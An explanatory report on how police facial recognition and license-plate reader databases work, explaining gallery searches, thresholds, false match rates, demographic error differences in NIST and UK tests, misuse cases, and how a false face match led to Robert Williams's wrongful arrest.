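# Police facial recognition and license-plate databases: how they work, whom they harm and how their use is limited

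## What police facial recognition and license-plate databases do

Police use facial recognition software to identify an unknown person by comparing a photograph of them with photographs of people whose names are on file. A license-plate database stores records from roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle, and police use it to find a particular car or work out where it has been. Investigators use both to get leads from camera images, but departments usually buy them from different companies, and many have only one.

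Police use these systems in four main ways. They search for a face after a crime, scan the faces of people walking past a camera, receive alerts when a wanted vehicle passes a plate reader, and search stored records of vehicles that passed earlier. A single burglary investigation could involve all four.

### One burglary, four uses

Suppose someone breaks into a hardware store at two in the morning and steals power tools. A camera above the register records his face at an angle and in poor light. A neighbor remembers a white van with a ladder rack, but not its plate number.

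The detective starts with the face. She takes a still from the store's video, the *probe image*, and submits it to software that compares it with a *gallery*, a collection of photos of identified people. This is a *retrospective search* because she runs it after the event on a stored image. For each comparison, the software computes a *similarity score*, which rates how alike the two faces are. A score of 93 percent does not mean a 93 percent chance that both photos show the same man. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 review, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, cautions that such scores may not correspond to the true probability of a match. An innocent man received a score of 93 percent in the case covered by Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

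The detective gets back a *candidate list*, a ranked set of look-alikes for a person to review. Its length depends on how the agency sets up the software. One setting returns a fixed number of the closest faces, however poor the likeness, so she would get names even if the gallery held no photo of the burglar. Another returns only the faces whose score reaches a *threshold*. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) uses a threshold in its experiment because officers commonly review every candidate above a certain score.

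A *false match* occurs when the software reports two different people as the same person. Engineers measure how often this happens in two ways. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return someone who scores at or above the threshold. The FPIR can be much higher than the FMR because a search of a million photos makes a million comparisons, any of which could produce a false match.

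Suppose the detective finds other evidence against one of the candidates and gets a warrant, but the man has left his last known address. If her department uses *live facial recognition*, she can add his photo to a *watchlist*, the list of people the system looks for. Cameras on a van or a pole then scan the faces of passers-by, and the software immediately compares each one with the watchlist. The system uses every passer-by's face as a probe image, even if police have no interest in that person. According to the Federation of American Scientists, London's Metropolitan Police report 100 arrests from face recognition used with mounted cameras.

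The detective can also look for the van. A *plate reader* (ALPR in the United States, ANPR in Britain) is a camera with software that converts the picture of a plate into letters and digits and stores them with the place and time. Each stored record of a vehicle passing a reader is called a *read*. Flock Safety, the leading American vendor, also records the vehicle's model, color and bumper stickers, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so the detective can search without a plate number. Flock accepts searches in ordinary phrases, and SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* gives "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed" as an example. The detective searches for white vans with ladder racks near the store between 1:30 and 2:30 and gets four.

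She then searches other cameras for the four plates to see whether any of the vans was also near two earlier burglaries. A network of readers can reconstruct a vehicle's movements over days or weeks (Seets, 2026, *What We Know*, Pew Research Center). The detective can look back only as far as the *retention period*, which is how long the system keeps reads before deleting them. Flock's standard period is 30 days, and the company plans to shorten it to seven on January 1, 2027. The system also keeps an *audit log* of her searches, which records who searched, when, for what and the reason given.

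One van fits, so the detective adds its plate to a *hot list*, a list of plates that trigger an alert. Each time a car passes a reader, the system instantly compares its plate with such lists, according to *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Many agencies also use lists from the FBI, which sorts them by topics such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person." When the van next passes a camera, nearby officers get the alert and may pull it over.

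### Estimates that officers act on

Both tools are forms of predictive AI, software that has learned from examples to estimate something unknown. Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, produces new text or images instead. The word "predictive" is a little misleading, since neither tool forecasts anything. A face search estimates whether two photos show the same person, and a plate reader estimates whether a smudged character is an 8 or a B.

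An officer then has to decide what to do about the estimate, which takes a further inference that the software does not make. Even if the plate reader got every character of the white van's plate right, the van may belong to a baker who drives to work at two every morning. A correct face match can also mislead if the man in the video was a customer and the burglar kept out of view. The software's accuracy therefore limits how good the lead can be, but what happens to the person concerned depends mostly on the quality of the police work that follows.

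### Where the galleries come from

The oldest kind of gallery consists of photos that police took themselves. The New York City police compare probe images with a gallery of arrest and parole photos, according to their policy on the technology, *Facial Recognition* (2026). Only people who have had earlier contact with the criminal justice system appear in such a gallery, though some may never have been convicted.

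Some police agencies can search driver's license photos, which include people who have never been arrested. In a 2019 comparison of Texas agencies by Biometric Update, a trade publication, police in the city of Irving searched mugshots from the local jail, while the state's Department of Public Safety had 24 million license photos to search. An attorney for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that many of the people in the license collection would assume police had no information about them. Georgetown researchers estimated in 2016 that police face recognition affected more than 117 million American adults, according to a passage reproduced by Justice Roundtable.

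More than half the states have also signed agreements to share face images with the FBI, according to a federal report cited by Biometric Update in January 2025. The Department of Homeland Security has a far larger database, which lets federal immigration agents access more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

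Clearview AI, a private company, built its gallery by scraping, or using software to copy images in bulk from public web pages. Fortune (2020) put the collection at 3 billion images in March 2020, taken from sites such as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. By June 2024 it had grown to 50 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, which also reported 2 million police searches, twice the figure of a year before. The company now advertises more than 70 billion images. These are Clearview's own figures, and they count images rather than people; one person may appear in hundreds. According to a Clearview AI brochure, an officer uploads a picture from a computer or phone, and the software compares it with the web images and any face databases the agency has added. People without a driver's license or an arrest record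 can be in the gallery because a friend posted a photo of them.

Clearview reached police largely through individual officers. It offered free 30-day trials to any law enforcement employee, Reason reported, and only later required them to state that a supervisor had approved. This made unofficial use easy, and some chiefs may not have known that their staff were running searches. Many small departments instead used the system of a larger agency nearby. Clearview also sold to federal agencies. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million contract with the company in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

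### How the tools developed

Takeo Kanade, a computer scientist, built the first fully automatic face recognition system for his doctoral thesis about 50 years ago. It located landmarks such as the corner of the mouth and compared their positions, but it did not work very well. From the late 1990s researchers instead trained software on many example faces, and in the mid-2010s large neural networks made it much more accurate, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some police forces adopted face recognition before those gains. Florida's Face Analysis Comparison & Examination System (FACES), which the Pinellas County sheriff operates with algorithms from the company Idemia, is among the longest-running systems in American policing, and 263 local departments were using it by mid-2022, according to Biometric Update. British developers produced license-plate readers in the mid-1970s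 for terrorism investigations. The plate-reader company Flock Safety was founded in 2017 and served homeowners associations before police departments, according to ASIS International, a security industry body. Its cameras are solar-powered and leased, so a town can set up a network quickly and with little construction.

### How widely police use them

Nobody has a full count of the American agencies that use facial recognition, as the Pew Research Center has observed. Cuellar and colleagues cite a 2022 Georgetown report's figure of at least 3,750 state and local agencies and 20 federal ones. That would be about a fifth of the nearly 18,000 state and local agencies that the National Policing Institute counted in 2018. The Federation of American Scientists puts the share at ten percent of police departments. The estimates may differ partly because a department that sends its photos to the county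 sheriff may or may not be counted as a user. Clearview alone claimed 3,100 American law enforcement clients in March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Ten percent looks low beside these numbers, but none of them comes from a survey of current use.

Clearview is one of the most widely used vendors of face search for police. Others include Idemia, Rank One Computing and DataWorks Plus, which became the Detroit police's first supplier in 2017.

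Plate readers are easier to count because they stand beside public roads and volunteers map them. Flock does not publish a total. DeFlock, a volunteer project, had mapped 133,607 readers of all makes by August 20, 2026, and about 82 percent of them, roughly 110,000, were Flock's, according to SlashGear. The ACLU (2026) put Flock's number above 120,000 the same month. Volunteers miss cameras, and cities add and remove them, so the safest figure for Flock is "more than 100,000", which Seets uses in November 2026.

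Estimates of Flock's police customers range from more than 5,000 to 7,000, the figure ASIS International reported in August 2026. Their cameras make more than 20 billion scans a month, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. With 120,000 cameras, that is an average of about 5,500 scans per camera per day. Logs obtained by EFF show that more than 3,900 agencies searched the data more than 12 million times between December 2024 and October 2025, an average of about 3,000 searches per agency.

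### Error, misuse and design

People object to these tools for different reasons, and a remedy for one complaint may do nothing for another. For any given harm, it helps to ask whether the software's output was correct and whether the officer had a proper reason to use the software.

*Harm from error* happens when the output, or a record behind it, is wrong and an innocent person is harmed as a result. For example, a stranger's face comes first on the candidate list, a plate reader misreads one character, or a hot list still shows a car as stolen weeks after its owner got it back. Careless police work also counts, as when a detective with a legitimate purpose submits a hopelessly blurred still, treats the top candidate as the culprit and ends up with the wrong man.

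*Harm from misuse* occurs when an officer searches for someone without a legitimate reason, even if the software returns a correct result. Fortune (2026) reported that police arrested an officer in August 2026 over more than 700 unauthorized searches for his estranged wife's vehicle. More accurate cameras would have made those searches more effective. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm that collects cases of plate-reader abuse, separates misuse from error in its records, using labels such as "Stalking" and "Non Law-Enforcement Use" for some entries and "Error" for others.

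*Harm from design* occurs even when the software is right and everyone follows the rules. A plate database records every vehicle that passes a camera, whether or not its driver is suspected of a crime. People who know that cameras record them may stay away from a protest, an effect that the Federation of American Scientists calls chilling. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates EFF's position that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not." The ACLU similarly objects to plate readers because the stored reads can expose the private patterns of a driver's life. This harm is much harder to measure than a wrongful arrest, and defenders of the cameras can fairly ask how a person is injured by a record that nobody looks at.

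Better algorithms reduce errors, but they leave misuse and the harms of the system's design unchanged or make them worse. Audit logs can catch misuse if someone reads them. Only collecting less data, keeping it for less time or narrowing the permitted searches changes the design itself. Local rules can also determine whether a use counts as misuse. EFF found that one hot list in use across the country targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. A stop based on that list is misuse in a state that forbids its police to help with immigration enforcement, but it may be an intended use in a state without that ban.

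## How a face search works and where its errors come from

When the detective in the hardware-store burglary uploads her still, the software first has to find the face in it. This step, called detection, can fail before any comparison begins. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of police software for the British government, the National Physical Laboratory reran searches by hand for 28 photos with odd results. In some the software could not find the eyes, and in others it matched a small second face in the background.

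The software then rotates and resizes the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, a step called alignment. A neural network converts the aligned face into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The four research systems used in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) turn a face of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. Developers train such a network on many pairs of photos. They adjust its internal settings, usually tens of millions, so that two photos of the same person get a higher similarity score and photos of two different people get a lower one, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The trained network can handle faces that were not among the training photos. It has already converted every photo in the gallery, so the search compares lists of numbers rather than pictures.

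A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity. It treats each vector as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If a face had only two numbers instead of 512, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, because the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

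The software repeats this for every photo in the gallery and sorts the photos by score. The closest face has *rank one*. If the agency has set a threshold, the software removes every photo that scores below it.

### Why a search can always return someone

A search without a similarity threshold always returns a top match, because some photo in the gallery must be the closest to the probe image. If police are looking for a burglar who has never been arrested and the gallery holds only mugshots, every name the search returns belongs to someone who didn't commit the burglary.

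High accuracy figures can hide this problem. In the British test, a search without a threshold put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 attempts, but the testers had made sure all of those people were in the gallery. Without a threshold, a search for someone missing from the gallery could return only wrong faces.

Police searches are often designed to run without a threshold, the minimum similarity score a photo must reach to be returned as a possible match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software that companies submit. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* treats accuracy without a threshold as the right measure for police investigations, in which people review the closest candidates. It recommends measuring accuracy with a threshold for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where nobody normally checks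 the result.

A threshold allows the software to return an empty list, but it also makes it miss some people who are in the gallery. At a strict threshold of 0.90, the British police software returned no wrong faces in searches for people who were not in the gallery, but it missed about 8 percent of those who were. At 0.70, it missed only 0.2 percent but returned at least one wrong face in 33 percent of the searches for people who were not in the gallery.

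A dispute between the ACLU and Amazon shows how much the choice of threshold affects the results. The ACLU ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent and that Amazon's documentation recommended 99 percent for police work. The ACLU replied that offering such a risky default with so little guidance was dangerous. Both points are reasonable, since a police department that never changes the default will get results like the ACLU's.

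Bhatta and colleagues looked for a better way to tell whether the person is in the gallery. Many galleries hold several photos of each person. If the rank-one face is the burglar's, his other mugshots should also rank near the top. If a stranger came first because of a similar beard, expression or lighting, the stranger's other photos probably lack that similarity and should rank much lower. The researchers ran each search twice, once with the searched person's photos in the gallery and once without them. They trained a small neural network to distinguish the two cases using the ranks of three additional photos of whoever came first.

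With mugshot-quality probes, this classifier was right in 88 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the face recognition system and the demographic group. In one comparison, limited to photos of African American men, it was right 98 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a similarity threshold. The gap partly reflects how strict a threshold the researchers chose. The classifier still reached 93 percent when they shrank the probe images to 28 by 28 pixels, but with an older face recognition system, its accuracy on images that small fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

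The method is promising but not yet ready for police use. It cannot work for someone with only one photo on file, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each kind of image damage. Their largest group had about 4,500 people, while police galleries can hold millions.

### How a larger gallery produces more false matches

Suppose the burglar is not in the gallery, and the software compares his face with one stranger's. The chance of a false match is the FMR, so the chance of avoiding one is 1 − FMR. To avoid a false match with all N people in the gallery, the software has to get every comparison right, which has a probability of (1 − FMR)^N. The FPIR is the chance that at least one comparison goes wrong:

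FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Most face search software carries out a search as N separate comparisons. For such software, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the false positive identification rate (FPIR) as approximately N × FMR, where FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison. The formula holds when N × FMR is much smaller than 1. It also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is a simplification, since a face with very common features may resemble many strangers at once.

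An FMR of one in a million sounds tiny, but it becomes a serious problem in a large gallery:

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1.6 million | 1.6 | 80% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.9% |

Good search software does much better than this. The Federation of American Scientists describes a NIST test in which the best algorithm searched 1.6 million mugshots with an FPIR of 0.3 percent, while missing about one correct match in 2,000. If that algorithm followed the formula, its FMR would be about one in 530 million.

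Some software does not follow the formula. NIST found that a significant minority of search algorithms do more than run N separate comparisons, and that some of these keep the FPIR constant as the gallery grows. They stabilize the highest scores that strangers receive, so adding strangers to the gallery does not put more of them over the threshold. An agency therefore cannot calculate its error rate from the formula unless it knows which kind of software it has.

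The size of the gallery also helps explain why a similarity score is not a probability. Suppose the burglar is in the gallery of 12 million and the software correctly places him above the threshold. With an FMR of one in a million, about 12 strangers will be above it too, so only one of roughly 13 names is right. If he is not in the gallery, all 12 or so names are wrong. Each stranger's score is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the two photos being compared.

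The scale is also arbitrary. According to NIST, some developers use scores from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 and others from 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a score can change between versions of the same product. A score out of 100 is easy to mistake for a percentage chance, as in the "93 percent match" with Dillon, the innocent Florida man mentioned earlier.

### Why some groups face more false matches

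The FMR is an average, and it can be much higher for some groups than for others. To estimate the risk for a person in group i, NIST adds up the expected false matches with each group in the gallery:

FPIR_i = sum over j of FMR_ij × n_j

Here n_j is the number of people from group j in the gallery, and FMR_ij is the false match rate between people from groups i and j. Like the shortcut N × FMR, this sum works only when the result is small. For larger values, NIST multiplies together the chances of avoiding a false match with each group and subtracts the product from 1.

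Suppose a gallery has 700,000 people from group A and 300,000 from group B. The false match rate is one in 10 million within group A and one in a million within group B, and the software never confuses people across groups. A search for someone from group A who is not in the gallery has about a 7 percent chance of returning a false match. For someone from group B who is not in the gallery, the chance is about 26 percent, nearly four times as high, even though group B makes up less than a third of the gallery.

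An algorithm that treats both groups alike can also produce unequal results. If the within-group FMR were one in a million for both, group A's risk would rise to about 50 percent, because there are more people from group A to confuse with one another. Any group overrepresented in a mugshot gallery faces this higher risk. Its members also face more false matches in total if police search for them more often.

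In December 2019, NIST published its first large study of demographic differences in facial recognition errors. It tested 189 algorithms, and many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one comparisons. In searches of a gallery, African American women had the highest false positive rates. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show the gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested that training photos mattered.

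Software has since become much more accurate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the error rate in NIST's mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. But differences between groups remain.

NIST described its current one-to-many test in slides updated in December 2025. The test searches about 858,000 high-quality photos from visa-style applications against a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photos of roughly 350,000 people. NIST groups people by sex and by four regions of birth, which stand in for ethnicity. In its examples, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times as high as for Eastern European women, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In another example, the rates stayed within a factor of three of each other.

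These ratios partly reflect who is in the gallery, which has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mainly within a group and grow in proportion to its size, then per comparison the ratio of 200 falls to about 60 and the ratio of 19 rises to about 50. The software may have had about the same trouble telling women apart in the East Asian and West African groups, despite their very different FPIRs. NIST warns that the FPIRs in this test do not carry over to other galleries.

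NIST's one-to-one tests avoid the problem by comparing pairs of people directly. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000. In the March 2025 results, as analyzed by the Federation of American Scientists, the top algorithm had an FMR of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. The second rate was 358 times the first, according to NIST's figures.

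That is the most extreme comparison, combining sex, age and region of birth. Small groups also make such ratios noisy. The averages for the ten best algorithms are more reliable: the FMR was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. Bad records could inflate even these ratios. If a visa office files a photo under the wrong name, a correct match is counted as a false one, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries.

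False matches occur even when both photos are excellent, mainly because different people can have similar faces. They are more common in one group than another when pairs of strangers in that group tend to get higher similarity scores, which can happen if the training photos included too few people from the group. The software normally applies one threshold to everyone, so a setting that is strict for one group can be loose for another. Misses depend heavily on photo quality, and a photographer can make them more common in some groups by underexposing dark-skinned people or failing to adjust the camera for someone very short. NIST finds much smaller differences between groups in misses than in false matches.

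### What happens with poor photos

NIST's demographic tests use photos from visa applications and border crossings, while police often have a dark, blurred still from a security camera. Researchers have few large collections of such stills with known identities, so Cuellar and colleagues generated 50,000 synthetic faces, whose image quality they could degrade in controlled steps.

In each run, the researchers selected a gallery of 167 faces to resemble the US population by race and sex. They then searched it for 167 faces, of which 83 were in the gallery and 84 were not. They varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head position and resolution of the images they searched with, one at a time, and repeated the experiment 256 times. The software was DeepFace with the ArcFace model, an accurate open-source combination, and it returned every face that passed a fixed threshold.

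As expected, blur and low resolution made the software miss more people. False positives, however, peaked when the images were close to their original high quality. Blurring a photo removes details that make a face resemble a stranger's as well as those that make it resemble its owner's, so fewer strangers reach the threshold for a match. Very bright or low-contrast images were an exception and could produce many false positives. The highest false positive rates were about one-twentieth of the highest miss rates.

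A blurred probe is still not safe, because this finding depends on a fixed threshold, which lets the software return nothing when the likeness is weak. If a department's system always returns the 20 closest faces, a blurred still will produce 20 names, and the right one is less likely to be among them. Cuellar and colleagues warn that, even with a threshold, false positives are most common when the photo is clear and investigators have the least reason to doubt the result.

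Black people, and Black women in particular, tended to have the highest false positive rates, and white men often had the lowest. As the images got worse, these differences shrank but differences in miss rates grew, and Asian and Black women were generally missed most often. The Federation of American Scientists cites some evidence that gaps between groups widen as the task gets harder, which fits the misses in this experiment better than the false positives.

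These patterns are more useful than the study's exact error rates. A gallery of 167 leaves very few chances for a false match. The image generator may also produce a narrower range of faces than exists in real life, and only about 5 percent of the usable synthetic faces were Black. Real stills usually have several defects at once, which the experiment did not test.

Cuellar and colleagues also compared face recognition with older forensic methods, using error rates from earlier studies:

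| Method | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Fingerprints | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 13 |
| Firearms | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 270 |

They conclude that face recognition is substantially more accurate than many traditional methods, even in difficult conditions and for the groups with the highest error rates. The comparison is less favorable than it looks because the face recognition figures come from one-to-one comparisons of good photos. By the formula above, a false positive rate of one in a million would give an 80 percent chance of a false match in a gallery of 1.6 million. They also note that critics have questioned the methods of the studies behind these figures.

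### The British police database

The best public evidence on software that police actually use comes from Britain. Police there search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, and it holds about 19 million photos of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test described here. The database uses Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan software.

The National Physical Laboratory tested this software with photos of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some teenage police cadets. It mixed their photos into a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photos it had left out of the gallery. The probes included selfies and snapshots with uneven lighting, but the faces were generally sharp and large.

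At a threshold of 0.90 no group had any false positives. At lower thresholds the groups diverged sharply:

| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

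Black women were about 100 times as likely as white women to produce a false positive at the 0.80 setting. At the looser 0.70 setting they were about five times as likely, but far more people were affected. At 0.80, Black women had the highest false positive rate and Black men had one of the lowest, a difference that separate averages for sex and ethnicity would hide. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between Black men and Black women was statistically significant.

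The strict threshold made the software miss some volunteers who were in the gallery, and the miss rate also differed by group. At 0.90 the software found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers in the gallery, 91 percent of the white volunteers and 87 percent of the Black volunteers.

A false match puts the person in the gallery at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly appear first on the list if police searched for people in proportion to arrests in England and Wales. White men made up about 69 percent of the arrests it counted but 29 percent of the wrong rank-one candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7 percent of the arrests and 27 percent of the wrong candidates, and Black women made up 1 percent of the arrests and 9 percent of the wrong candidates. If police had searched for each group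 equally often, Black women would have made up 37 percent of the wrong candidates. The laboratory pointed out that whom police search for can therefore matter more than the algorithm's bias.

The threshold that police use is secret, but it is probably 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office wrote that at the police setting the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches, provided that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the figure was 97.4 percent at 0.85 and 99.0 percent at 0.80.

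Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Many of the lost leads may have been wrong, because a strict threshold of 0.90 removed only about 8 percent of the software's correct matches in the laboratory. Some would have been correct, however, and blurred probes, which lower the scores of true matches too, could account for part of the drop.

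More recent figures suggest that the setting is still loose. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites a police inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. Far fewer searches lead to an identification. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches of this database and a separate child-abuse image database, or about 2 percent. The counts cover different forces and searches, but together they suggest that police cannot confirm anyone on most candidate lists.

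The live database may also produce many more false positives than the laboratory found, because it is about 105 times as large as the test gallery. If Cognitec's software follows the basic formula, an FPIR of 0.2 percent in the test would rise to about 19 percent, and the 2.7 percent that the laboratory measured across all groups at 0.80 would rise to about 94 percent. These are rough estimates, because the live database has a different mix of people and Cognitec's software may limit the effect of gallery size.

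### How far better software solves the problem

Companies reply that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company finds a gap of about 1.5 times between racial groups, far below the ratios in NIST's tests. The Federation gives no data to support the company's figure, but there is independent evidence of progress. The Federation compared successive algorithms from eight companies and found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps across region of birth, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had grown, and the other companies had mixed results.

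A large ratio between groups' error rates can also matter little if errors are rare enough. If an algorithm made one mistake in a billion searches for one group and two in a billion for another, it would be biased by a factor of two, but hardly anyone would be harmed. When the photo is clear and the threshold is strict, the companies' argument is fairly strong.

Police do not always have the best software, however. The Police National Database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the company released in 2020, and Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the British results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has since had an Idemia algorithm tested for a new national service, and says police can use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. But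 the old software also had such settings, and police gave up a stricter threshold because it produced too few leads. The new algorithm will be an improvement if it still finds most suspects at a threshold where the groups are treated alike, and if police keep that threshold.

Better software also cannot restore detail that a camera never recorded. British police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some users had uploaded blurred probes or pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Gallery photos can be just as poor. A "sizeable portion" of the custody photos that Scottish police took between 2019 and 2024 are unusable for face matching, according to Biometric Update's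 *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The algorithm that performed best on mugshots had a miss rate about 18 times higher, around one in 30, when it compared kiosk photos with visa photos. Kiosk photos are much better than most security footage.

Human review of the candidates may catch some of these errors, but it comes too late if an investigator has altered the probe image. Cuellar and colleagues cite a case in which an officer copied facial features from sharp photos of other people and pasted them onto a poor picture of the suspect before running the search, so the vector represented a face that belonged to nobody. The Federation of American Scientists recounts another case, in which a search failed because the surveillance image was too poor. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson and searched with a photo of Harrelson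 instead. Even a perfect algorithm would have returned people who looked like Harrelson, whether or not they looked like the suspect.

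## How a false face match leads to an arrest

Several people have to act before a face search leads to an arrest. An analyst usually picks one face from the candidate list, and a detective treats that person as a suspect. A witness may then look at a photo lineup, and a judge has to sign a warrant. Any of them could notice that the software has matched the wrong person. In the wrongful arrests that have become public, nobody caught the error in time, often because each person trusted the previous person's judgment.

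### Robert Williams and the ninth face on the list

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in January 2020, in the first American arrest publicly linked to a false face match. His lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of the search. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan et al., 2025) reconstructs the search from an expert witness's report.

Investigators had three stills from a security video, each with few pixels on the face. Guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a group of big-city police chiefs, call for a person to judge whether a picture is good enough before anyone searches with it. The image quality was "poor," according to the record, but the search went ahead.

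The software compared the probe image with about 49 million photos, including current and expired Michigan driver's licenses and arrest photos. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An expired license photo of Williams came ninth on one list, and he wasn't on the other. His current license photo was also among the photos searched, but neither algorithm returned it. Its absence was a warning sign, though the poor quality of the probe image could also explain it. The state police analyst saw several features that Williams shared with the man in the still and chose him as the lead.

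Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the store's video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams, but this showed only that he looked more like the man in the video than the other five did, and the software had already found that resemblance. Police got their warrant using only the face match and the lineup, according to the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*.

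In Williams's case, the quality check was the first step to fail, and the lineup was the last that could have caught the error. Officers arrested him in his driveway in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent 30 hours in an overcrowded cell, according to Michigan Public's *Farmington Hills man sues Detroit police after being wrongly IDed* (2021). Detroit has since settled his lawsuit and agreed to restrict how its officers use face searches.

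### How well people compare faces

The chiefs' association calls the analyst's review "arguably the most important" step. But people are much worse at comparing strangers' faces than at recognizing someone they know. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people judged whether pairs of sharp, well-lit photos showed the same person and were right about 90 percent of the time. The two photos of each person were taken in a single session, which made the task about as easy as possible. The Kent Face Matching Test used photos taken an average of almost nine months apart, with more varied poses and lighting. Sixty untrained people were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

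Merino and colleagues tested how much worse people are at matching faces when one of the photos is blurred. They showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of mugshots, with equal numbers of Black and white men. Half the pairs showed the same man twice. The researchers used face recognition software to select hard pairs, such as two different men with a high similarity score, because a candidate list is full of such look-alikes.

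One photo in each pair stayed sharp, like a gallery photo. The researchers shrank the other until it had between 30 and 5 pixels between the pupils, then enlarged it for display. Forensic guidance recommends 64 to 128 pixels for face recognition software, so even the best of the shrunken photos had less than half the recommended minimum. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "yes," "probably yes," "unsure," "probably not" or "no." The researchers also ran the pairs through the ArcFace model.

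| Pixels between pupils | People, all pairs right | People, pairs of strangers right | People's certainty | Software, all pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The results for pairs of strangers matter most for wrongful arrests. At 10 pixels, participants correctly rejected only 57 percent of these pairs. Their certainty, measured by counting a firm answer fully and a "probably" as half, had barely fallen. They also answered faster when the picture was worse. An "unsure" could not count as a right answer, so the scores below 50 percent probably don't mean that people did worse than chance.

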